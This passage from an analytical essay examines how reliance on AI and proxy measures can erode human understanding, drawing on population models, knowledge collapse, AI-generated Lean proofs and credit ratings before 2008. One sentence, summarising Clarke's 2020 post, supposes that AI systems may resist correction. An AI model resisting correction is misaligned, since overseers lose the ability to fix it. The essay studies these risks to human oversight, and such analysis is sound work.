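A temporary advantage can therefore have lasting effects. Lambiotte simulated a population with low adoption and an AI benefit of 0.6, temporarily raised the benefit to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. A few people also switched at random, so there was always someone to copy. When the advantage lasted 15 units of time, the population went back to independent work in all 20 runs. It stayed dependent in 30% of runs when the advantage lasted 16 units, and in all runs when it lasted 17 or more. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 16 units is roughly four months. If skills faded four times more slowly, the advantage would have to last more than twice as long to have the same effect.

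The outcome also depends on who has the skills. Lambiotte's results imply that a population with 70% of people using AI, an average skill of 0.6 and a benefit of 0.6 will probably return to independent work if all the non-users and 43% of the AI users are experts. If only 30% of the non-users but 73% of the AI users are experts, the population will probably become fully dependent, because the AI users' skills fade before many of them switch back.

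In both population models, people see what others actually earn, so neither model includes a misleading proxy. If people saw only a score, a few months of inflated scores should have the same effect as a few months of low prices, and correcting the benchmark afterwards would not return the population to its earlier state. This is again an inference that does not appear in either paper.

### Losing what a community knows

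The loop could also affect shared knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Good decisions need both. When people work hard on their own cases, they also add a little to general knowledge, as a programmer does by posting the solution to a rare bug. They get almost none of the benefit of this contribution, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to work.

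An AI that gives accurate advice on particular cases improves decisions today, but people then make less effort to learn. Without enough new contributions, general knowledge goes out of date. Learning about a case is then less useful, so the next generation makes even less effort.

Whether this spiral can lead to collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when it becomes less rewarding. Acemoglu and colleagues express this sensitivity as an elasticity, with a critical value of 4. At that value, a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 34%.

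The threshold of 4 comes from comparing how fast the effort needed and the effort people make fall when knowledge is already scarce. If the stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. The reward for effort falls by a factor of √2, so with an elasticity of 4, the effort people make also falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, it falls only to a half, which is more than maintenance requires, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

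Below 4, better AI reduces general knowledge but can't destroy it. Above 4, there is a tipping point if the AI is not too accurate. Communities that start with more knowledge than the tipping point keep a high level, and those that start with less eventually lose it all. At the tipping point, a shortfall of one unit in this generation leads to a shortfall of more than one in the next, meaning the loop gain is above 1. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level of knowledge until the two meet. If AI is more accurate than that, every community eventually loses all its general knowledge, however much it started with.

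Posts on social media presented the paper as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that collapse is conditional and that the paper never estimates how strongly people's effort responds. Effort may hold up well in professions with strong norms or, according to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, mandatory training. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people might put the effort they save into harder problems and so add more to general knowledge than before.

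The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI helps design new proteins. In an extension where AI does generate knowledge, the worst outcome is little knowledge rather than none, and the other results hold as long as AI can't fully replace human effort. If it could, society would keep its knowledge even though people would still lose understanding.

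In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticizes the model for having identical generations that never overlap, and argues that overlapping generations would change its conclusions about stability. Older experts who keep teaching would slow the decline, but they would prevent it only if the people they taught became able to teach others. The evidence on beginners who learn with AI makes that uncertain.

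### How much the proofs depend on their assumptions

Together, these models show that a runaway loop can arise without anyone being foolish or lazy, because sensible reactions to short-term results are enough. Huang and Vishnoi prove this for their basic model, as do Acemoglu and colleagues for theirs, while Lambiotte derives the thresholds mathematically and confirms them in simulations. But none of these papers uses data from a real institution to set the parameters that determine whether the loop runs away.

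The agreement among several models is little reason for comfort or alarm, because they all assume that people lose skill or make less effort when they use AI. Most also assume that this makes AI more attractive. If the first assumption were wrong, all the models would be wrong, like Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers that rest on one unproven theory.

Huang and Vishnoi's model assumes that people keep delegating more for as long as the AI does better, however small its advantage, until they have handed over everything. This makes sense if all tasks are alike. If tasks vary, people might hand over only those that the AI does better, so delegation could stop partway. Huang and Vishnoi do consider an AI that is better at some tasks than others, but the people in that version still respond only to its average performance.

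With a decay of 2 and a delegation of around a third, each extra percentage point of delegation eventually lowers skill by about 1.1 points. If people delegate half a point more for each point of skill they lose, and no more, the loop gain is about 0.56 and an initial loss slightly more than doubles. The gain reaches 1 only if they delegate about 0.9 points more for each point they lose. In this example, the decay of skill alone would not produce a runaway loop without the assumption that people's response has no limit.

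The models also describe skill at a task, which is not the same as understanding. In Huang and Vishnoi's basic model, people can compare their own work with the AI's perfectly, even when they have almost no skill left. Simulations in which less skilled people made noisier comparisons still produced two outcomes, but noise can make people either overrate or underrate the AI's work, while the proxies in the feedback loop would mostly make them overrate it.

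### What researchers would have to measure

Huang and Vishnoi explain how to fit their model to a real group of people. Researchers would need to record the share of tasks that people delegate, the errors they make without AI, and the errors the AI makes on similar tasks. They should choose the tasks for unaided work at random, because people who choose for themselves may keep only the tasks they are still good at. Researchers could use changes in these measurements over time to estimate how quickly skill decays and how quickly delegation adapts.

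Huang and Vishnoi demonstrate the method on invented data. A person with a skill of 0.7 starts by delegating 20% of their tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.8, and over four periods their delegation rises to 38% while their skill falls to 0.6. The fitted model predicts that they will become completely dependent on the AI. Real data with this pattern would be worrying, but a better AI or harder tasks could also produce it. A more convincing test would randomly delay some people's access to AI. If early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who started equally skilled, this would count against the model.

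The important quantities in the population models are how quickly people lose an unpractised skill, how quickly they relearn it, and how long they stick with their choice to use AI. Frigerio and colleagues cite estimates that people lose half of an unpractised cognitive skill within weeks to months. Lambiotte notes that researchers often measure how much less people learn while using a technology, but less often measure how much of their existing skills they lose. Measuring the speed of relearning would be especially useful, because that speed determines whether a dependent population can recover.

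To apply the knowledge-collapse model, researchers need to estimate how strongly effort responds to its reward, which is the elasticity that the critical value of 4 refers to. They could vary what people gain from learning something and record how hard they work at it. Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring how much effort falls as AI becomes more accurate, which would be informative but is a different elasticity. Researchers would also need to know whether shared knowledge is shrinking or just moving elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi cite research in which questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be reasoning less, or they may be doing the same reasoning in private chats.

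To measure how errors become hidden, experts would also have to keep checking the AI's score against a ground-truth sample, a small random set of cases that they judge as carefully as possible. Researchers could ask people to rate the AI themselves, to see whether those with less understanding were more likely to believe a score that made the AI look better than it was.

The most direct approach would be to measure the loop gain. Experienced engineers usually leave teams for reasons that have little to do with AI. When one leaves, researchers could test the remaining engineers soon afterwards and again a year later, and compare them with similar teams that had lost nobody. If the team's understanding fell by 10 points at first and eventually settled 15 points below that of the other teams, the gain would be about a third. A single team would provide little evidence, but engineers leave often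 enough that researchers could study many teams.

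## What can slow or reverse the loop without intervention

As the loop advances, it can also set off balancing forces, which are changes that reduce reliance or increase understanding. Suppose each unit of lost understanding causes a further loss of 1.1 units, but also causes failures that lead people to relearn 0.3 units. The loop gain is then 0.8, and an initial loss of 1 unit grows until it levels off at 5. If people relearned only 0.05 units, the gain would be 1.05, and the loss would keep growing without limit, though more slowly than without relearning.

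### When failures are easy to see

In the 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented a method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and used common sense.

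The bad proxy did no harm because Dantzig knew enough about food to see the failure at once and could ignore the advice. An AI agent that carries out its own plans gives people less chance to reject them, and people who have lost understanding may not recognize a bad plan.

Competition can expose bad proxies too. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* objects to Christiano's scenario on the grounds that chasing an easy measure usually backfires. A company that maximizes revenue growth, for example, is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for growth it can sustain. The post makes an exception for organizations whose success depends on people who look only at the measures, such as politicians.

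Christiano replied that profit, user numbers and survival are also easy to measure, and that companies can pursue them through short-term tactics. If he is right, competition removes proxies that mislead a company about its own survival, but does little about harm that doesn't affect the company. For example, a software company soon learns that its tests miss crashes, because customers leave, but it may never learn that the tests miss a slow leak of customers' personal data.

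A team is also less likely to notice an increase in failures that are rare. If hidden faults double outages from two a month to four, the team can expect 12 in a quarter instead of six, and will probably notice. If they double serious accidents from one every ten years to one every five, the chance of seeing none in the next three years only falls from 74% to 55%. Three years without an accident are therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

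Sometimes people see failures only through the proxy. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a hypothetical executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently and the dashboard looks better. The post also discusses leaded petrol, which immediately made engines run more smoothly but did harm that became clear only after decades of widespread use. Correction also came late for credit ratings before 2008.

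Research fields differ in how often an experiment or a proof exposes a mistake. Biologists can usually test a disputed claim, while philosophers and people who forecast the distant future mostly have to argue, and their disagreements last longer. Visible failures should therefore protect against bad proxies better in biology than in long-range forecasting.

But even in biology, a field that no longer understood its experiments could collect plenty of data and still not correct itself. Suppose two methods of timing how fast brain cells reabsorb a chemical messenger give about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would produce the same two numbers. The conflict would end only when someone realized that one method actually times how fast the chemical leaves the gap between the cells.

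### Failures that people notice but don't fix

*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives several reasons why people may also keep using a proxy they know is bad. A police chief may realize that an algorithm lowers reported crime but reduces fairness, and keep it because a rise in reported crime would hurt their career. Companies that profit from a proxy may lobby against restrictions. People may honestly disagree about whether things have got worse, since most of what they can measure is improving. They may also depend on the AI systems too much to stop using them, or the systems may resist correction.

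Dependence matters most for the loop because a team that discovers its AI reviewer is missing serious faults can resume reviewing only if its engineers still know how. Otherwise, the team will probably look for a better AI reviewer, and the failure will have increased its reliance on automated evaluation. Similarly, when engineers on OpenAI's team could not keep up with cleaning up poor code, the team set agents to grade and fix it. Failures are therefore more likely to restore understanding early in the loop, before people have lost the necessary skills.

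Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of unreviewed AI-written changes on GitHub fell, which could be an example of early correction. Project owners may have learned from bad code to look more carefully, but the data don't show why the share fell.

### Trusting people who understand

Nobody understands every part of a modern airliner, yet flying is very safe. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that relying on other people's knowledge can be rational. If you have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, you have good reasons to believe the claim, even if you could never follow the expert's reasoning. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Someone who insisted on working everything out personally would know much less.

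An engineer can therefore stop understanding the billing code without harm, as long as a colleague still does. How many such colleagues a team needs depends on how easily it loses them. Suppose a system has 200 parts, and each person who understands a part has a 10% chance of leaving or losing touch with it before anyone can replace them:

| People who understand each part | Parts that nobody understands afterwards, on average |
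|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 |

So two or three people per part may be enough, if they lose their understanding independently. But they may all stop reading the code at once because they have started using the same AI tool. If there is a 10% chance of this for each part, the team will lose its understanding of about 20 parts, however many experts it started with. The team also needs people who know how the parts fit together, which this calculation leaves out.

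Hardwig's argument may extend to trusting a machine as the expert, as long as some people can still check its answers. If an AI has answered hundreds of questions about the billing code correctly, its next answer deserves some trust, but the engineers know its record only because they could check those answers. As the code changes, they have to keep checking, so somebody has to keep understanding at least part of the code. A second AI could do some of the checking, but Hossain and colleagues found that strong AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. A machine could plausibly hold most of the detailed knowledge of a system, but it could not safely replace the few people who remain able to test it.

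Even human experts help only people who can find good ones. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that someone who knows little about software can't distinguish good engineers from bad ones, and that people tend to forget this outside their own field, as when readers find gross errors in a newspaper article on their own subject and then trust the next article. The post also imagines a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder. If one AI adviser tells him that a strange powder will explode and another that it will let him see distant places, he doesn't know enough to choose between them, and testing the powder is dangerous.

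### How thermometers and theory improved each other

Relying on measures can also increase understanding. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists learned to measure temperature without a reliable thermometer to check their instruments against. They began with the feeling of hot and cold. Early instruments roughly agreed with that feeling, which was reason enough to use them, and the instruments could then be used to correct what people felt. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has just been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water, but a thermometer gives the same reading in both cases.

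Instrument makers needed fixed points to put numbers on a thermometer's scale, and boiling water was an unreliable one. Its temperature depends on the air pressure, the container and how much air the water contains. The Geneva scientist Jean-André De Luc spent weeks shaking the air out of water and could then heat it well above its usual boiling point before it boiled. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, because the steam's temperature varied less.

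This still left a circular problem. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, and checking that seems to require an accurate thermometer. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got around this by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used a theory of heat to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. Physicists used the theory to calculate the small corrections that air thermometers needed.

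Instruments and theories thus improved each other. One reason is that the experimenters looked for disagreements and tried to explain them. De Luc, for example, investigated the water that did not boil when he could have ignored it. The experimenters also had several kinds of instrument with different faults, so they could use one to expose the errors of another. And nobody was optimizing the thing being measured to produce good readings, which would have made the remaining errors harder to find.

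Someone could apply Regnault's test to a benchmark by rewording its questions without changing their difficulty. If a model's score changed a lot, the benchmark would be measuring something other than the intended ability. But a stable score would be less reassuring than agreement between Regnault's thermometers, because developers might have trained the model on both versions. Progress in thermometry also took more than two centuries, during which temperature did not change, while people who evaluate AI agents often have only months before the next model arrives.

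### Proofs that a machine has checked

A few proxies almost always match their target. Lean, for example, is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, then barring a rare bug in Lean, the formal statement has been proved, however hard an AI worked to get the proof accepted.

Human checking is less dependable. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about quantum computers. Other researchers thought they had proved it in 2019, but they withdrew the proof after a reader found what looked like a fatal flaw, as Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. In November 2026, Physical Superintelligence announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the conjecture. The company also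 released a complete version of the proof in Lean.

The conjecture is about formulas that take many yes-or-no inputs and give a number between 0 and 1. Roughly, if such a formula is not too complicated and its result varies enough, at least one input must noticeably influence the result. An ordinary computer can then imitate a quantum computer on most random inputs by looking up the most influential input, then the most influential of those that remain, and so on until the rest hardly matter.

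In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture and had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because experts had gone over it and understood it, which is the kind of trust Hardwig defends. Four of those experts explained the proof in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which organizes it into four main steps and relates each to earlier mathematics. They accepted weaker numerical results to make the main ideas clearer. They also used Anthropic's public models while working on the explanation, so AI helped people recover the understanding that it had made unnecessary for finding the proof.

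The certificate could not prevent people from misunderstanding the theorem. Aaronson reports that one computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that it ended the dream of quantum supremacy, the hope that quantum computers will outperform ordinary ones. The theorem rules out only one type of quantum advantage, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist, and it doesn't affect the well-known quantum method for factoring large numbers. People had to understand the result to see this, even if they trusted the proof.

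People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version uses a type of number that includes zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but a different mistake could produce a true statement that is much less interesting than the intended one. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

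Reading a theorem's statement usually takes much less work than reading its proof, but it can still take a lot. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, depends on a library of more than 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of those lines, or 2%, contain the definitions that determine what the theorem says. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

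A certified proof may also differ from the one that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof can still be correct, but someone who studies the written version to learn why the result is true is studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

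### When people can catch up

Understanding a proof can be far easier than finding it. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimates that finding a proof of another conjecture took hundreds of thousands or millions of times as much effort as fully grasping it. If AI proofs were usually like that, mathematicians could let machines find them and still understand them soon afterwards.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a less encouraging case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November 2026 as millions of lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof a day later. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a written paper would run to about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge guessed that most of the material was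 unnecessary. A shorter proof may be possible, but someone still has to find it and work out the main ideas.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians should be able to share and understand a proof, because it then gives them reasons to believe a theorem without having to trust anyone. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a similar point in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". The Aaronson–Ambainis proof shows that AI proofs can meet De Toffoli and Duede's standard once experts have worked through them. Whether experts will do this for most proofs depends partly on how long it takes. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and Friedman reports that its models spent an average of three hours on each result.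 An expert who needed two weeks to understand each paper would take about 28 years to work through them all.

Proof checking therefore makes errors much less likely to go unnoticed, but it doesn't keep people's understanding from declining. It may speed the decline, since a mathematician who no longer has to check a proof has one less reason to study it. Outside mathematics, proof checking can help only with goals that someone can state exactly. A company could prove that its billing code applies the listed prices correctly, but not that customers will find the prices fair.

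### Resistance to AI

People may also delegate less because they object to AI itself. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', for considering only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that these accounts treat society as passive while technology advances, although new machines have often provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers later attacked threshing machines, and film and television writers fought over the use of AI in their 2023 strike. Jedlička also expects responses to vary between countries because their laws and institutions differ.

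Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the feedback loop, because the loop doesn't require AI to keep advancing. In Huang and Vishnoi's basic model, the AI's skill never changes, yet people can still become completely dependent on it. If AI development stopped tomorrow, a team that judged its code only by automated tests could keep losing its understanding of the code.

The models leave out resistance to delegation, which could change their results. In Huang and Vishnoi's standard example, starting with 30% delegation led to full skill, while starting with 35% led to none. A union agreement that cut delegation by five percentage points could therefore decide the outcome if it came early enough. If some countries kept doing the work by hand, others could still learn from them.

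People are more likely to resist losses they can see, though. Weavers knew when machines had taken their jobs, but an engineer may not notice that they understand less than they did last year. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students preferred the agent that left them understanding less of their own code. Jedlička accepts that some harms become clear only once a society depends on the technology, as happened with fossil fuels. He also warns against survivorship bias, since escaping earlier technological traps doesn't guarantee that we will escape the next one.

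Resistance could also strengthen the loop. Porter's history suggests that experts adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust them. If people who distrust AI companies demand published test scores, they will get more proxies, but there may be no more people who understand the systems. By contrast, a strike that wins writers the right to do their own first drafts keeps them in practice, even if they trust the scores.

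## A test case: credit ratings before and after 2008

Financial regulators have already tried to break a loop much like this one. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of regulators, central banks and finance ministries, concluded that rules based on credit ratings had weakened investors' own ability to judge loans. The FSB's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) set out how to restore that ability. ("CRA" stands for credit rating agency.)

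A credit rating is a grade that an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's gives to a bond or other debt to indicate how likely the borrower is to repay it. The top grade is AAA. Investors want debt that the borrower will repay, and the rating is a proxy for that.

A mortgage-backed security entitles its owner to part of the payments on a large pool of home loans. The banks that create them divide the pool into slices called tranches. Owners of the senior tranche get their money first and owners of the junior tranche bear the first losses, so the senior tranche can be much safer than the loans themselves. Before the crisis, banks also bundled lower-rated tranches from many pools and sliced the bundle again to create collateralized debt obligations (CDOs).

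### Making top-rated securities out of risky loans

Suppose every mortgage has a 10% chance of default. A senior tranche based on two mortgages loses money only if both borrowers default, while the junior tranche loses money if either does. A bank then bundles the junior tranches of three such pairs. The senior tranche of this bundle loses money only if all three junior tranches do.

| | Chance of loss if borrowers default independently | Chance of loss if they all default together |
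|---|---|---|
| One mortgage | 10% | 10% |
| Senior tranche of two mortgages | 1% | 10% |
| Junior tranche of two mortgages | 19% | 10% |
| Senior tranche of three junior tranches | 0.7% | 10% |

If borrowers default independently, the bank can turn its riskiest leftovers into something safer than the original senior tranche, but slicing achieves nothing if a nationwide fall in house prices makes everyone default together. Real borrowers are somewhere in between, so the rating depends heavily on an assumption about how closely defaults are linked. *Origins of the Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, describes a belief at the time that repackaging mortgages this way could diversify and transform their risk.

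Buyers could hardly check this themselves. A CDO with tranches from 100 pools of 3,000 mortgages each depends on 300,000 borrowers, and an analyst who spent five minutes on each loan would need more than 12 years. Even then, the analyst couldn't tell from the loan files how many borrowers would default at once. The FSB points out that in some cases investors also had less access to information about the loans than the agencies did.

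Regulation gave buyers another reason to rely on ratings. Under the standard version of the international bank rules published in 2004, a bank needed £8 of capital (its own money, available to absorb losses) for a £100 loan to a company rated BBB, but only £1.60 if the company was rated AAA.

Banks that created securities therefore had good reason to aim for the top grade. The economist Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that foreign demand for safe debt made it hugely profitable to bundle risky assets and sell the senior tranches. According to the commission, tranches below triple-A could be hard to sell, and CDOs created new demand for them. The commission's 2010 staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, records that Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007.

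The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Some may have fallen by only a grade or two, and a downgrade does not mean that a security defaulted. But a top rating is of little use if it usually doesn't last. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 tranches of all kinds that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated triple-A.

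This fits Goodhart's law. A bank that wants a triple-A rating at the lowest cost should look for loans whose risk the agency underestimates, since these pay more interest for the same rating. It can also ask several agencies and use the highest rating, which is called ratings shopping. If three honest agencies make independent errors of typical size 1, the highest of their ratings will be about 0.85 too high on average. Benmelech and Dlugosz found suggestive evidence of ratings shopping. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, and their downgrades were more severe.

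### Did investors lose their own judgment?

Credit ratings could be a very good test of whether relying on a measure makes people worse at judging results, because the rating agencies mainly took over the judging.

The FSB states that official use of ratings reduced the capacity of banks and other investors to assess credit risk. In a press release, it adds that the rules had given ratings an official "seal of approval" (FSB, 2010). These claims are the informed opinion of regulators who had watched the crisis closely but had not measured anyone's understanding. Neither document gives the number of credit analysts firms employed before and after they came to rely on ratings, or shows how well those analysts could spot a bad loan.

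Four years later, in a peer review of its members' progress, the FSB (2014) made a slightly different claim, that the rules had reduced firms' incentives to develop their own capacity. CDOs were obscure until the 2000s, so most buyers had probably never been able to analyse them. That is closer to cognitive debt than to deskilling, because these buyers had no such skill to lose. An analyst might have judged an ordinary company loan as well as ever while the securities on offer became too complicated to follow.

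It is also unclear whether weaker judgment made investors rely more on ratings. Lower capital requirements and demand for safe assets could both have increased reliance even if every analyst had kept their skills. A better test would compare how investors with and without their own mortgage analysts chose among securities with the same rating. If those with analysts avoided the worst securities, the other investors' lack of understanding must have mattered.

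### Conflicts of interest and the housing boom

Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gave a simpler explanation in 2010, saying that the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis "for the money". The companies that create securities also pay for the ratings, and the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities. The trade publication Banker & Tradesman reported that internal documents released by the subcommittee in 2011 showed that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had failed to act on their own warnings about the mortgage market. If so, the two agencies understood more about the market than their ratings revealed.

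The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission said the collapse of the housing bubble set off the crisis, and blamed the bubble on low interest rates, easy credit, scant regulation and toxic mortgages. The boom hid bad ratings for years. While house prices were rising, borrowers who couldn't pay could usually sell or refinance, so few loans failed.

Conflicts of interest explain why ratings were too high, but not why buyers accepted them, since buyers knew that issuers paid the agencies. Buyers may have been unable to tell a good triple-A security from a bad one, as the loop hypothesis suggests, or they may not have cared. A bank that doubted a rating could still profit from buying the security, which paid more than other triple-A debt and required just as little capital. Incentives can therefore explain the buyers' behaviour as well as the agencies'.

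The FSB's *Reducing Reliance on Credit Ratings* ranks these causes differently, describing overreliance on ratings as a key problem that the agencies' incentives made worse. The evidence seems to favour Levin's order. Bad incentives and the housing boom probably caused most of the damage, and buyers' poor understanding removed one of the few checks on it. Nothing in the record shows that each loss of understanding caused the next.

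### Taking ratings out of the rules

The FSB's principles call on regulators to remove ratings from laws and rules wherever possible, but only once they have a safe alternative. Large banks should assess everything they hold, and every bank should disclose what share of its assets it has not assessed itself. Supervisors could encourage this by limiting the share of assets that banks judge by ratings alone, or by requiring more capital for assets that banks have not assessed themselves. The FSB accepts that small investors will still use ratings, because an agency can analyse a bond once for thousands of them.

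The United States went furthest in removing references to credit ratings from its rules. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to remove references to ratings that could lead people to rely on them mechanically. The European Union aimed to delete such references from its law by 2020 if it found alternatives.

The FSB's 2014 peer review found that authorities had made good progress in removing ratings from laws but much less in finding replacements. Very few countries' plans proposed another standard, although investors were supposed to adopt one by the end of 2015. Ratings also remained in private contracts and investment mandates, which Dodd-Frank didn't cover. Every pension fund in one survey still used ratings, and more than 90% had formal guidelines directing them to.

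Some institutions rebuilt their own analysis. Eleven central banks had set up in-house credit teams, and the central banks of Canada and Britain had added internal committees to challenge their teams' conclusions. But six central banks still used ratings as their main measure of credit risk. One of them was the US Federal Reserve, even though the United States had reformed its rules the most thoroughly.

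Others adopted different proxies. US regulators based some capital requirements on country risk classes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. French banks could use the central bank's ratings of companies. Large investment funds built models that used market prices, such as the cost of insuring against a default. The FSB warned against replacing ratings with a few other measures, because investors who all watch the same measure tend to sell at the same time.

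A bank's own risk model can be one more proxy, even though using it may look like a return to understanding. A bank can hold less capital if its model estimates less risk, so it has a reason to prefer models that give low estimates. Models chosen in good faith can also mislead. In a simulation based on corporate defaults from 1920 to 2011, banks that estimated risk from the previous five years suffered losses greater than their capital about ten times as often as the rules intended. After a few calm years, their data no longer included the last crisis.

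The peer review mostly compared laws and plans, so it is better evidence of what regulators deleted than of what analysts understood. It also came out before most of the deadlines. Regulators could have tested understanding directly by showing analysts old securities without their ratings and asking which ones later failed. Banker & Tradesman notes that Dodd-Frank did little to change who pays for ratings, so the agencies' main conflict of interest remained.

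### Would a simpler measure have worked better?

Perhaps regulators needed only a better proxy, not more understanding. In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued that bank rules had become too complex. They thought regulators might do better with simple rules, just as a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

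They compared two measures of how much capital a bank has. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but counts safer assets as less than their full value. Among about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, the leverage ratio clearly distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived, and the risk-weighted ratio did not. A later analysis extended the sample to 116 banks, of which 42 failed:

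| | Median of failed banks | Median of surviving banks | Failed banks flagged minus surviving banks flagged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.5% | 4.7% | 40 |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 7.9% | 8.3% | 22 |

The last column uses whichever cut-off worked best for each measure in hindsight, so both would do worse in a real forecast.

Complexity may not be the reason, because the risk-weighted ratio in these data sorted assets into only a few categories, counting a company loan in full and a mortgage as half. But most regulators enforced this ratio before the crisis, so banks had a reason to work around it. With £8 of capital, a bank could hold £100 of company loans or £200 of mortgages and report a risk-weighted ratio of 8% either way, but its leverage ratio would be 8% with the loans and 4% with the mortgages. If its assets counted as only a fifth of their value, as top-rated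 company loans did under the 2004 rules, it could hold £500 of them and still report 8%, with a leverage ratio of 1.6%. The Swiss bank UBS, which needed a rescue in the crisis, had a leverage ratio of 1.7% at the end of 2006.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) compared regions to separate the two explanations. In a sample of 76 large banks, they confirmed that the leverage ratio was the best single predictor of failure and the risk-weighted ratio the worst. But the order was reversed in North America, where regulators had also limited leverage before the crisis. Haldane and Madouros's analysis of US banks likewise found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. This is consistent with Goodhart's law, though Buckmann and colleagues caution that banks in different regions may have faced different risks. Splitting 76 banks by region also leaves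 few failures to compare.

If they are right, the leverage ratio worked well partly because few regulators were using it, and it should work less well now that international rules include it. A combination of measures is harder to work around. Buckmann and colleagues found that three measures together worked better than any single one when regulators want to catch more than 80% of failures.

Even a combination of measures can miss what a knowledgeable person would notice. The US bank Wachovia had a healthy leverage ratio of 5.6%, and it would have passed a checklist of four measures that flagged 82% of the banks that failed. Its large holdings of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, helped bring it down. Seeing that danger required looking at what the bank had lent and to whom.

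### Ratings and AI evaluation

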